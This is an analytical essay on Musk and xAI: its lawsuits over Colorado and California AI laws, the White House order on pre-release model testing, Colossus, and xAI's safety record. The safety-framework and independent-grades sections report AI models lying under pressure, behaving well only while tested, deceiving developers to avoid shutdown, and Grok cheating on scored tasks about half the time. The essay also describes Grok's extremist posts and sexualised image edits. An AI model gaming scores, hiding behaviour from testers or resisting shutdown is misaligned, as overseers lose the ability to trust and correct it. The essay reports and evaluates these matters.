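Colorado's SB24-205 was the first broad state law on AI. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024, and legislators later delayed its start to 30 June 2026. It covered AI that plays a substantial part in "consequential decisions" about a person, such as whether to hire them, lend them money or admit them to a college. It aimed to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", in which an AI system unlawfully treats or affects people differently because of characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability. A program that screens job applications could do this without anyone intending it, for instance if it learned from past decisions by managers who preferred men.

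The law set different duties for developers, who make AI systems, and deployers, the businesses that use them. The National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* summarises both sets of duties.

- Developers had to use "reasonable care" to protect people from foreseeable risks of discrimination. They also had to tell deployers, the public and the state's attorney general how they were handling those risks.
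- Deployers had to run a risk management programme and assess the impact of their systems every year.

Only the attorney general could enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

On 9 April 2026, xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company asked the court to declare the state's AI law unconstitutional and to stop Weiser from enforcing it against xAI. xAI said the law would cover Grok, even though it is a general chatbot, because customers can use it to screen CVs or process mortgage documents.

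xAI's main argument was about free speech. It treated Grok's answers as its own expression, since it chooses the training data and decides how the model should respond. To take reasonable care against discriminatory results, it said, it would have to redesign, retrain or constrain Grok, for example by changing the mix of training data. The law also exempted efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI concluded that Colorado was allowing discrimination it liked and punishing discrimination it disliked, and was therefore forcing the company to take the state's side in a political dispute. It relied partly on a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites that conflicted with her beliefs.

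This argument has a gap, because the exemption let companies use AI to widen a pool of applicants but did not require it. Brianna Titone, one of the law's sponsors, told Government Technology that its whole point was to prevent discrimination. A score that helps decide whether someone gets a mortgage also looks less like an opinion than Grok's answer to a history question does. xAI's argument about unintended effects is stronger, because a developer that must prevent unequal results even when nobody intended them may well have to adjust its model with race and sex in mind.

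The vagueness argument seems stronger. The Constitution requires laws to be clear enough for people to know what they forbid. xAI objected that the law did not properly define terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "historical discrimination", and that Weiser would both decide what they meant and enforce the law. Whether a general chatbot counts as high-risk depends on how customers use it, which the developer may not know. xAI could also quote Weiser, who had called the law "really problematic" the previous summer.

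*xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (Cahill, 2026) describes xAI's two other claims. xAI argued that Colorado was regulating business in other states, because the company develops Grok outside Colorado and has no offices there. It also argued that the diversity exemption violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

Near the end of its introduction, xAI added that the law would put Colorado's political preferences ahead of "the national economic and security imperative of American AI dominance". None of its constitutional claims depended on that sentence, and the lawyers seem to have written it for the Trump administration as well as the judge.

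### The Justice Department joins in

The administration was looking for cases like this one. In December 2025 Trump signed the order on state AI laws that his staff had been drafting around the time of Musk's dinner with Vance. A president cannot cancel a state law by himself, so the order relied mainly on lawsuits. According to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux*, it set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department and directed the attorney general to challenge state laws that did not fit the White House's "minimally burdensome" approach.

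On 24 April, fifteen days after xAI sued, the Justice Department asked to join the case as a party with its own complaint, and the court agreed. The intervention was the administration's first move in court against a state's AI rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*.

The department based its case on equal protection, which limits a government's power to treat people differently by race or sex. It argued that Colorado was breaking this rule by making companies prevent unintended differences between groups, which would push them to consider race and sex, and by excusing deliberate discrimination if the purpose was diversity.

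Officials gave two different reasons for intervening, both in the same press release (Justice Department, 2026). Harmeet Dhillon, who runs the department's civil rights division, said such laws made AI companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology", referring to diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. Brett Shumate, who runs its civil division, said success in the AI race would depend on removing barriers to innovation. Shumate's reason is accelerationist, while Dhillon's would apply equally well to a law about school admissions.

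The December order had already told the department to find such cases, so it didn't need encouragement from Musk to act quickly. Still, his company gave the administration its first case, against a law that many people in both parties found hard to defend.

### How the Colorado case stands

No judge has ruled on any of xAI's arguments. On 27 April a magistrate judge approved an agreement between xAI and Weiser. Weiser agreed not to enforce the law, or any replacement, until 14 days after the court ruled on a request from xAI for a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continues. xAI agreed not to file that request until Colorado had adopted detailed rules, after which it would have 28 days to do so.

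Colorado replaced the law on 14 May. The new version, SB 26-189, no longer includes the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programmes or the yearly assessments, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). From January 2027 developers will have to tell deployers what a system is for, how they should not use it, what kinds of data it was trained on and what its limitations are. Deployers will have to tell people when AI materially influences an important decision about them. They must also explain unfavourable decisions and, where commercially reasonable, let the person ask for a human to reconsider.

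The lawsuit probably wasn't the main cause of this retreat. Polis and Weiser had wanted to change the law for nearly two years, and a working group that Polis set up published a proposed replacement on 17 March, three weeks before xAI sued. The suit may have added urgency. The National Law Review attributed the effort to replace the law partly to pressure from the Trump administration.

Colorado adopted its final rules in late November. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) points out that this started xAI's 28-day period to seek an injunction, which ends roughly in mid-December.

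xAI said it sued because Colorado wanted to change Grok's answers for ideological reasons. The new law no longer contains the duty that supposedly required this, and most of what remains for developers is paperwork, so what xAI does next should be more informative than the original suit. Dropping the case would suggest its stated reason was sincere, but if it carries on, it probably objects to state regulation more generally.

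### Training data in California

xAI had already sued California over a law that is almost entirely about paperwork. AB 2013, which Newsom signed in the same month that he vetoed SB 1047, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI, which produces text, images and similar material, to publish a high-level summary of the data they trained it on. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, considers what this would mean for an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok learned from one of her drawings. She might find out where a dataset came from and when someone collected it, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

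xAI sued in December 2025, just before the law took effect. It argued that its choice of training data is a trade secret, so forcing it to publish the information would amount to taking its property without compensation. It also argued that the requirement violated its right to free speech.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law in early March 2026. He agreed that xAI could sue, because the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. But xAI had to show that the particular information it would have to publish was a trade secret, and he found its claim too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticizing the company for resorting to "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

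Bernal ruled against xAI but wrote that the company had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", as quoted in MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). That was not enough for a preliminary injunction, which usually requires a company to show that it is likely to win.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November. The judges seemed sceptical of xAI's position, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They brought up recent decisions in which their court had upheld laws requiring companies to disclose information about drug prices and climate change. By 28 November they had not published a decision, so AB 2013 remains in force.

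xAI had an obvious commercial reason to sue. A summary of its datasets could help competitors, and could help writers and artists who want to sue it for copyright infringement. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the opposing case, which the institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, made in a brief to the court. It argued that large technology companies control what the public can learn about AI systems, and that laws like this one let people make informed decisions about them.

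### Whether the lawsuits contradict his support for SB 1047

Colorado's law was meant to prevent unfair decisions about jobs and loans, and California's training-data law was meant to let people know where the data came from. SB 1047, by contrast, was meant to prevent catastrophes. Someone could consistently want strict rules on catastrophes and none on bias or training data. xAI made a similar distinction in Europe, where it signed the chapter on catastrophic risks and refused the ones on transparency and copyright.

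Musk could say that opposing Colorado's law was a safety measure. By late 2025 he was arguing that an AI becomes dangerous when its developers train it to put political values above the truth. If so, a state that required such training would increase the risk. xAI made a milder version of this point at the start of its complaint, warning that whoever controls the dominant models could quietly change what people accept as true, but it called this a danger to human knowledge rather than to human survival. Musk's theory doesn't help much with the California case, because publishing a summary of its training data doesn't require xAI to change Grok.

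xAI is not known to have sued over SB 53, which succeeded SB 1047 in narrower form and took effect on the same day as AB 2013. This also supports the more generous reading, because SB 53 would have been an obvious law to challenge if xAI opposed every state AI law.

xAI's arguments could apply well beyond bias and training data. It told the Colorado court that a state should not regulate a model developed elsewhere. If judges accepted this, New York might struggle to apply the RAISE Act to xAI, which is based in California. And if forcing a company to describe its training data violates free speech, forcing it to publish a plan for preventing catastrophes might too. Courts might treat the two requirements differently, since they are often more lenient about purely factual disclosures. But a company that wanted to preserve strict safety laws would have some reason to avoid setting precedents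 that opponents of those laws could use.

Some of xAI's complaints about Colorado's AI law would also have applied to SB 1047. Both measures required developers to take "reasonable care" against things that other people might do with their models. Opponents of SB 1047 thought this was unfair, but Musk supported the bill. xAI has been less willing to accept that kind of uncertainty when the harm is discrimination, though discrimination is harder to define than the mass casualties SB 1047 addressed.

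Musk's support for SB 1047 in 2024 consisted of a post, whereas the lawsuits show that xAI will spend money to fight rules it dislikes. On balance, they do not show that Musk has abandoned his 2024 position.

### The order Trump decided not to sign

The order that Trump was supposed to sign on Thursday 21 May 2026 addressed a kind of danger that the lawsuits don't cover. That spring, Anthropic had limited the release of Mythos, a model that could find and exploit security flaws in software. Officials worried about what hackers or foreign governments might do with such a model. After weeks of discussion with the industry, the White House drafted the order, which would let companies give federal agencies access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. The agencies could then test for dangerous capabilities and prepare defences.

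The system would have been voluntary, and the draft ruled out a compulsory licence for new models. Some of Trump's allies had wanted compulsory tests. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic favoured the voluntary version. A senior White House official told Politico that the companies had all agreed to abide by it, according to The Daily Beast's *Rift emerges inside White House over AI regulation*.

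Trump called off the ceremony hours before it was due, when some executives were already on their way. He told reporters he did not like parts of the order and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

Reporters broadly agree on the role of David Sacks, who had stepped down as AI czar in March. Officials had briefed him on the order that week, and he told them he could live with it, though he wanted less than 90 days. On Wednesday night he began objecting. On Thursday morning he called Trump without telling White House staff and "derailed it", a senior official told Politico (Cai, Haslett and Wendler 2026, *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*).

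Sacks argued that voluntary reviews could become compulsory in practice, that they would slow companies down in the race with China, and that a future administration could abuse them. The officials who had drafted the order replied that it would not delay minor updates or bind any future president. The reviews might not have stayed voluntary for long, because a company that refused a test its rivals had passed would look as if it had something to hide. But a future president who wanted compulsory reviews could order or propose them whether or not Trump had signed anything.

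### Who else called, and when

Accounts differ about Musk and Zuckerberg.

Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reported that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks all spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. It did not report what Musk said. One of its sources gave the main reason for the delay as Trump's own dislike of regulation, and dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted". ("Doomer" is a rude word for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe, as Musk sometimes does.)

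Semafor went further, reporting that the three men had persuaded the White House to call off the order. Its sources said they succeeded because Musk and others appealed to an "accelerationist crowd" that included some of Vance's staff and officials at the National Economic Council, which advises Trump on economic policy.

The Washington Post's report, which another outlet republished as *Silicon override* (2026), is the most detailed of the three and the hardest to interpret. Three people told the Post that technology leaders, including Musk and Zuckerberg, had warned Trump that the new system could hold back AI. But one of these people gave a timeline that makes Musk look less important. According to this person, Trump first decided to postpone the signing after talking to Sacks and other industry leaders. He spoke to Musk and Zuckerberg later, on Thursday afternoon, and then told his staff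 that the order could not move forward.

| Account | When Musk spoke to Trump | Musk's effect on the decision | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | Between Wednesday night and Thursday morning | Not stated | Unnamed people |
| Semafor | Not stated | He helped persuade the White House to call off the order | Unnamed people |
| The Washington Post | Thursday afternoon, after Trump had postponed the signing | He helped persuade Trump not to go ahead | Three unnamed people, one of whom gave the timing |
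| Cai and colleagues, for Politico | No call from Musk mentioned | Not stated; they name only Sacks | Unnamed people, including a White House official |
| Musk | After Trump had declined to sign | None | His own posts |

Other outlets repeated the story, mostly from these reports, and some changed it. Axios had quoted the "doomers" remark from an unnamed source without saying who that person worked for. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* attributed it to a government official, and Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order* seems to attribute it to Sacks or to all three men.

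### Musk's denial

Musk denied the Post's report in a post on X soon after it appeared. "This is false," he wrote. "I still don’t know what was in that executive order." He said that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign it. Meta also disputed the report, saying that Zuckerberg spoke with Trump after the president had dropped the order. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* includes both denials. The Post added Musk's reply to its article but kept its original account. Musk does not appear to have described his conversation with Trump in more detail since.

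His denial deserves to be taken seriously because he made it under his own name, while everyone who contradicts him is anonymous. Meta's version of Zuckerberg's call and the account of one of the Post's own sources fit the same order of events. Politico, which had the fullest account of what Sacks did, did not report a call from Musk. When Trump eventually signed a new version, WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* attributed the May reversal to objections from Sacks and AI companies.

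The reporters' sources may also have had their own reasons for blaming Musk. Sacks had just surprised several White House officials, and losing to a group of billionaires might have been less embarrassing for them than losing to one former colleague. "Everyone hates each other in the political tech space," a government official told Axios.

On the other hand, Musk had good reason to deny lobbying against a safety measure, given his public warnings about AI. Axios and Semafor both named him among those who intervened, although they may have shared sources. His denial also omits what he said to Trump, which matters most. If the Post's source is right about the afternoon, Trump gave his staff the final word only after talking to Musk, so even a late call could have made a difference.

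Sacks probably stopped the order. Musk talked to Trump around that time, by his own account, but the evidence isn't good enough to say Musk helped stop it.

Musk said he still didn't know what was in the order, although the White House had briefed technology executives about it and Axios had published the details that week. Even if that is true, it is odd for him to have missed them if he thinks there is a 20 percent chance of annihilation, though he was running several companies and may have been busy.

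xAI's own conduct that month complicates the picture. Along with Google and Microsoft, it agreed in May to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute, review its models before release, according to TechYes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026). That makes it less likely that Musk objected to voluntary testing as such. He might still have considered the order unnecessary, though, because his company was already cooperating. Sacks made a similar argument to Trump.

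### Why this would be the hardest episode to explain

If Semafor's account is right, this episode is harder to reconcile with Musk's warnings than anything xAI has done in court. He can defend the lawsuits by saying that bias and copyright have nothing to do with human survival, but he can't say that about the order. It covered only the most advanced models and was meant to find dangerous capabilities before the public could use them. It carried no fines and any company could refuse, whereas in 2024 he had supported compulsory audits and large penalties for similar dangers.

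A conversation with Trump while he was making up his mind could settle the question, and Musk would have used his access to oppose the sort of testing he once asked for.

He might still have had honest reasons. The order was mostly about cyberattacks, and he may think these have little to do with a superintelligence that escapes human control. But SB 1047 also covered major cyberattacks, and a model that can break into computers is presumably harder to contain. He could also have feared that officials would use the tests to censor AI, or that a 90-day wait would help China. Those are reasonable grounds for seeking a shorter wait or tighter limits on what officials could test, but weaker grounds for wanting no order at all. Other companies asked for a 14-day wait, according to Cai and colleagues.

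The order Trump signed on 2 June was nearly identical to the May draft, Tech Policy Press noted, and kept both the voluntary system and the ban on compulsory licensing. It shortened the 90-day period to 30 days, a change Sacks had secured, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

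## What xAI built and how carefully

xAI raced ahead of its rivals in building data centres, but its models have mostly trailed those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Critics of Musk as an AI developer usually complain that xAI both raced ahead and took less care than its rivals. There is better evidence for the second claim, though much of it concerns what xAI has published rather than what its staff do in private.

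### Colossus

xAI trained Grok in a group of data centres in and around Memphis, Tennessee, which it calls Colossus. It built the first in 122 days, when a site of that size would normally have taken years.

- June 2024: The Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group, announces the project.
- December 2024: The first site is fully running, with 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips that need up to 150 megawatts of power.
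- Early 2025: xAI doubles the number of chips to 200,000.
- December 2025: xAI buys a third building, which it expects to raise its capacity to nearly 2,000 megawatts. It plans to have at least a million chips.
- September 2026: Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates the capacity of the second site, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. That makes it the largest AI data centre in operation.

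Colossus 2 can use roughly as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. The expansion was expensive, and xAI had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion.

xAI could build this quickly partly because it didn't wait for the power grid. It brought in portable generators that burn natural gas, 14 of them at first. In spring 2025, volunteers flew over the site with thermal cameras and found at least 33 giving off heat. Environmental groups said xAI needed air pollution permits to run them. xAI replied that the generators were temporary and complied with the law, and the county health department gave it a permit that July.

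The dispute then moved to Colossus 2. In April 2026 the civil rights organisation NAACP and other groups sued xAI, alleging that it was running turbines there without the permits the federal Clean Air Act requires. Reuters reported in July that xAI had installed 59 turbines without federal permits, near mostly Black neighbourhoods that already had high rates of lung disease.

Although air pollution in Memphis is unrelated to human extinction, the turbines are some evidence of what xAI does when it would have to wait for approval. Most AI safety proposals would also require it to wait for approval.

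### Where Grok ranks

xAI started late and caught up fast. It released the first Grok in November 2023, Grok 2 in August 2024, Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 in July 2025. Grok 4 was probably its high point. Artificial Analysis, a company that combines several tests of AI models into one index, ranked it first at its launch, and OpenAI's GPT-5 overtook it about a month later.

xAI then made smaller updates for a year before it released Grok 4.5, which Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, covered alongside new models from OpenAI and Meta. Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026), and Grok 4.7 on 21 September. At the end of September, two of Anthropic's models held the first two places on Artificial Analysis' index. By November the contest for the lead seems to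 have been between newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger Zvi, in *AI #195*, described as close on two separate indices.

Musk seems to agree that xAI is behind. In August 2026 he reportedly renamed a group chat of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete". He also shared data showing that Grok trailed its competitors, and warned that anyone who wasted chips could be fired. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* reports these details second-hand from a New York Times investigation, but they are consistent with the rankings.

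Building a leading model takes skilled people as well as computing power, and xAI had lost many of the people who knew how to use its chips. They included all 11 researchers who founded it with Musk, the last of whom left in March 2026. xAI had also relied on OpenAI's work. At the trial in April, Musk said xAI had "partly" used distillation from OpenAI's models to develop Grok. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which is an inexpensive way to catch up with competitors but a poor way to surpass them. Musk added that AI companies generally do this to each other.

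OpenAI later cited its experience with Musk's companies as a reason to stop supplying its models to Cursor, a coding product SpaceX had bought. It changed its mind in December after SpaceX accepted stronger limits on its use of the models and their output, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

xAI may be speeding up AI more through its data centres than through Grok. The New York Times put Anthropic's rent at about $3.1 billion a month, up from the $1.25 billion that SpaceX disclosed in May. Google also rents capacity, for $920 million a month from October 2026 by SpaceX's own filing, though the Times gave a lower figure. So Musk is supplying two of the companies at the frontier with the means to go faster. They would presumably have found chips elsewhere, but probably later or at a higher price.

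This gives him some power to slow things down. Either side can end the Google agreement with 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026. He has shown no sign of wanting to use this power, and in November he told the DealBook Summit that Anthropic wanted considerably more capacity.

### The safety framework

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, xAI promised to publish its safety plan by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. xAI (2025) just met the deadline with a first draft dated that day, but the draft left the choice of tests and limits to a future version. In another draft ten days later, xAI (2025) gave its limit for a test of practical virology as a placeholder, "X%", with 15 percent as an example.

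Dataconomy (2025) reported that the draft applied only to unspecified future models "not currently in development" and that it did not specify how xAI would identify or carry out safeguards. xAI had promised a finished version within three months, by 10 May, but did not publish it until 20 August.

In the finished version, xAI (2025) sorted the dangers into malicious use and loss of control, and set one numerical limit for each.

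- **Malicious use:** A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI wrote the test with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics.
- **Loss of control:** A model must lie less than half the time on a test called MASK.

xAI has a fairly concrete plan to keep Grok from helping people make biological and chemical weapons. Working with outside experts, it identified five steps at which an attacker might need help: planning, getting around controls on supplies, obtaining materials, understanding the theory, and carrying out laboratory methods. Automatic filters scan conversations for these topics and block the answer. For cyberattacks, xAI relied mostly on training Grok to refuse clearly criminal requests, because outside testers had found its models less capable than a human professional.

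The plan for loss of control, the danger Musk talks about most, is much weaker. In a MASK test, the tester asks a model a neutral question to find out what it treats as true, then pressures it to say something else. Under the plan, a model that lied in 49 percent of these tests would pass. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", meaning a powerful system with aims that lead to disaster. It also reported that xAI had not replied.

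The objection seems right, because a chatbot that misleads people when pressed is a different problem from a system that deceives its developers to avoid being switched off. A dangerous system might also recognise the test and behave well until it was over. xAI acknowledged in the same document that models may act differently when they can tell they are being tested.

xAI also left itself a lot of room. It wrote that the benefits of releasing a model might outweigh the risks that a test had found. If it learned of an imminent catastrophe, it "may" shut a system down.

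xAI has since rewritten the framework at least twice. In the December version, xAI (2025) stated that it complied with California's SB 53. For the version dated 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) took much of its terminology from the safety chapter of the EU code. xAI now treats large-scale manipulation as a separate danger, promises a full risk assessment at least once a year, and commits more firmly that it "will only proceed" with developing or releasing a model if it judges the risks acceptable. But xAI removed the numerical limits, so outsiders can't tell what risks it would consider unacceptable.

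Both rewrites followed new legal duties. xAI was three months late with a framework it had promised voluntarily, but had one ready the day before SB 53 took effect. This lends some support to Musk's 2024 position that the law should require such plans.

### Grok 4 and its missing safety report

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, while the finished framework was still overdue. Large AI developers usually publish a report with a new model that describes how they tested it for dangers, such as whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. xAI published none, Fortune (2025) reported.

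Samuel Marks of Anthropic publicly called the release reckless, although he conceded that other companies' practices had flaws too. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety completely irresponsible. Both worked for competitors, but anyone could check that the report was missing. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities.

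xAI published its first such report in August, along with the framework. The public had been using Grok 4 for six weeks by then. Google had also been late with a report that spring, so xAI was not the only company to release a model first and document it afterwards. It was unusual in having never published one before.

### Independent grades

The most thorough comparison comes from the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI an F, or 0.65 on a scale that goes up to 4.3. xAI ranked seventh of nine companies, ahead of only China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+.

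Seven experts, including Stuart Russell, graded the companies in six areas using 37 indicators. They relied on public information up to 3 June 2026 and on a questionnaire, which five companies returned but xAI did not. Each company's overall score is the average of its scores in the six areas.

The previous edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), gave xAI a D and ranked it fourth of eight companies, but those in fourth to eighth place were nearly level.

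| Area | xAI, December 2025 | xAI, July 2026 | Best grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D | D- | C+ |
| Current harms | F | F | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | D | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | D | F | B |
| Information sharing | C | D | B+ |

xAI lost the most ground on information sharing and governance. The image scandal of early 2026 can't explain its fall, since it already had an F for current harms. The reviewers found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. They also found that nothing in its framework connected a failed test to a decision about releasing a model, and that nobody had clear authority to make that decision. The June 2026 version of the framework partly addresses the first of these points on paper, but it came out after the reviewers had graded the companies.

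On existential safety, which includes extinction risk, Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies, including xAI and Meta, an F. xAI's grade was typical, but this is the subject Musk worries about most, and his warnings don't seem to have made his company any better prepared than Meta, whose founder rarely gives such warnings.

Companies earn points on the index for disclosure, so one that worked carefully in secret would score badly. They are also scored on whether they endorsed the institute's own superintelligence statement. But the institute has no obvious reason to be unfair to Musk, who has donated to it.

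Gray Swan, an AI safety company, runs a tracker that tests, among other things, how often a model cheats by exploiting a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. This matters for loss of control because it shows a system pursuing the score instead of what people wanted. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9 percent of the time. The rate was 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 percent for Anthropic's best models, and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

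The test used only 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings. The gap between Grok and the two leading companies is too large for the small number of scenarios or Kolter's board seat to explain easily.

### Two public failures

On 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly", after complaining that its answers were too liberal. On 8 July, the day before Grok 4 launched, Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed an update, active for 16 hours, that included instructions not to fear offending politically correct people and had led Grok to imitate extremist posts by X users. The company removed the instructions. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please, and a Polish minister said he would report xAI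 to the European Commission.

The incident raises a problem for Musk's theory that the right values will make AI safe. xAI tried to adjust Grok's values in the direction he wanted, and for most of a day Grok behaved in ways he certainly didn't want. There was no risk of extinction, and engineers could switch the update off, but it was a small example of the loss of control he warned about in 2014.

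The other failure, which lasted longer, began in late December 2025, when users of X started asking Grok to edit photographs of real women and children to show them undressed or in sexual poses. Grok often did. In January X limited image generation in Grok's replies to paying subscribers, though it remained free in the Grok app and on Grok's website. Later that month X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made. Regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok.

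Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews technology for families, rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" that month in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). It cited poor age checks and content moderation failures.

xAI had plenty of warning. Dataconomy had mentioned in May 2025, seven months before the scandal, that Grok would undress photographs of women on request. On 1 December 2026 New Mexico sued Musk personally, along with xAI, X and SpaceX. The state alleges that Grok made sexual images of real children there and that the companies ignored warnings from staff, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). No court has tested these claims.

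These failures are relevant to the risks of superintelligence, though Musk might disagree. To address those risks, xAI would also have to notice a problem, decide that it is serious and accept a loss of users or speed to fix it. It was slow to do that when the problem was simple and already public.

### Grok in the federal government

Neither failure stopped the federal government, xAI's largest potential customer, from doing business with it. On 14 July 2025, six days after the Hitler posts, the Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received similar ones. In September the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, agreed to offer each agency 18 months of Grok for 42 cents. In January 2026, during the image scandal, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said Grok would run on the Pentagon's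 networks.

Musk had left the government before the first of these deals. The Pentagon contract is weak evidence of favouritism because his main rivals had the same terms, and 42 cents is a promotional price. The contract does show that officials weren't very worried about Grok's record.

The companies later differed over what the military could do with their models. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost its contract. xAI has committed to military AI "without ideological constraints". One might expect someone who fears losing control of AI to want some limits on its use in weapons. Musk could answer that an elected government should set those limits, not a company.

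### What changed after September 2026

xAI launched Grok 4.7 nine days after Musk endorsed Amodei's call for slower progress. According to Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, the release did include improvements to safety, but it was still the third new Grok in under three months. The other companies were no more patient, and IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* lists a run of new products from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the first days of October.

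xAI doesn't appear to have appointed outside evaluators with the kind of access Amodei proposed. OpenAI had made a start by November, with evaluators whom Zvi called "somewhat embedded". xAI still has to hire the auditor it promised in the White House accord, so it may yet do something similar. Nor does it seem to have paused any training for safety reasons, as OpenAI did twice that summer and autumn.

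xAI has cut back some of its work. It dropped its AI companions, animated characters for users to talk to, in September, and in November it disbanded the 60-person team behind Grok Imagine, its image and video generator. IBTimes UK points out that the generator itself may continue. These cuts could make another image scandal less likely if xAI releases fewer such products, or more likely if nobody is left to maintain the safeguards. They were not a slowdown at the frontier. Tesla engineers who had been working on a separate AI project reportedly moved to improving Grok's core abilities, and Musk told staff to aim for more revenue from each chip.

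## Why he does both: his own reasons and other people's explanations

Musk has given several reasons for building something he thinks might kill everyone, and people who have watched him or worked for him have suggested others. At least six explanations are plausible, and more than one may be true, since he can fear AI and also want to make money from it. But each implies somewhat different behaviour, so his record is some help in choosing between them.

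### Better him than somebody else

Musk's own explanation is that other people will build superintelligent AI whatever he does. According to a machine-made transcript on Readwise, he said at xAI's launch event in July 2023 that he had long been reluctant to work on it. But he now thought he could only be "a spectator or a participant", and that a spectator could do little to influence the outcome.

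He gave a similar reason for founding OpenAI. Google had bought the AI company DeepMind and, by his estimate, employed about three quarters of the world's AI talent, so he wanted a nonprofit as a counterweight. In April 2023 he told the Fox News presenter Tucker Carlson that he would create "a third option" to Google and Microsoft, TechCentral reported.

There is some evidence that Musk means his warnings about AI. He says he used his only private meeting with President Obama to encourage AI regulation rather than to promote his companies (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk agrees A.I. will hit people ‘like an asteroid’*). In 2022 he told engineers at Neuralink, his brain implant company, "We need to get there before the AI takes over," a remark Olson took from reporting by Ashlee Vance, one of Musk's biographers. The remark is better evidence than most of his warnings because he was talking to his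 own staff.

Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, also expected Musk to build AI for this reason. In 2021, while a doctoral student, he predicted that Musk would rejoin "the fight to build safe advanced AI" in 2023, according to Time. He advises xAI for $1 a year and owns no shares in it, Fortune (2024) reported, so he has little financial reason to flatter Musk. But he made the prediction before xAI existed, so it isn't evidence of how careful the company would be.

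If Musk builds AI because he would be more careful than others, xAI should be more careful than its rivals, but it came seventh of nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's latest safety index. His first attempt, OpenAI, became by his own account the sort of company he had founded it to oppose. When he launched xAI, he argued that it would be freer to do the right thing because it had no public shareholders. SpaceX now owns xAI, and he chose to take SpaceX public to raise capital faster, as Zvi noted in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*.

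Zvi also quotes an objection from the AI safety writer Rob Bensinger, who argues that people don't have to accept superintelligence because they can still press governments for an international ban. Musk did not sign the 2025 statement calling for one.

### Whether a curious AI would keep people alive

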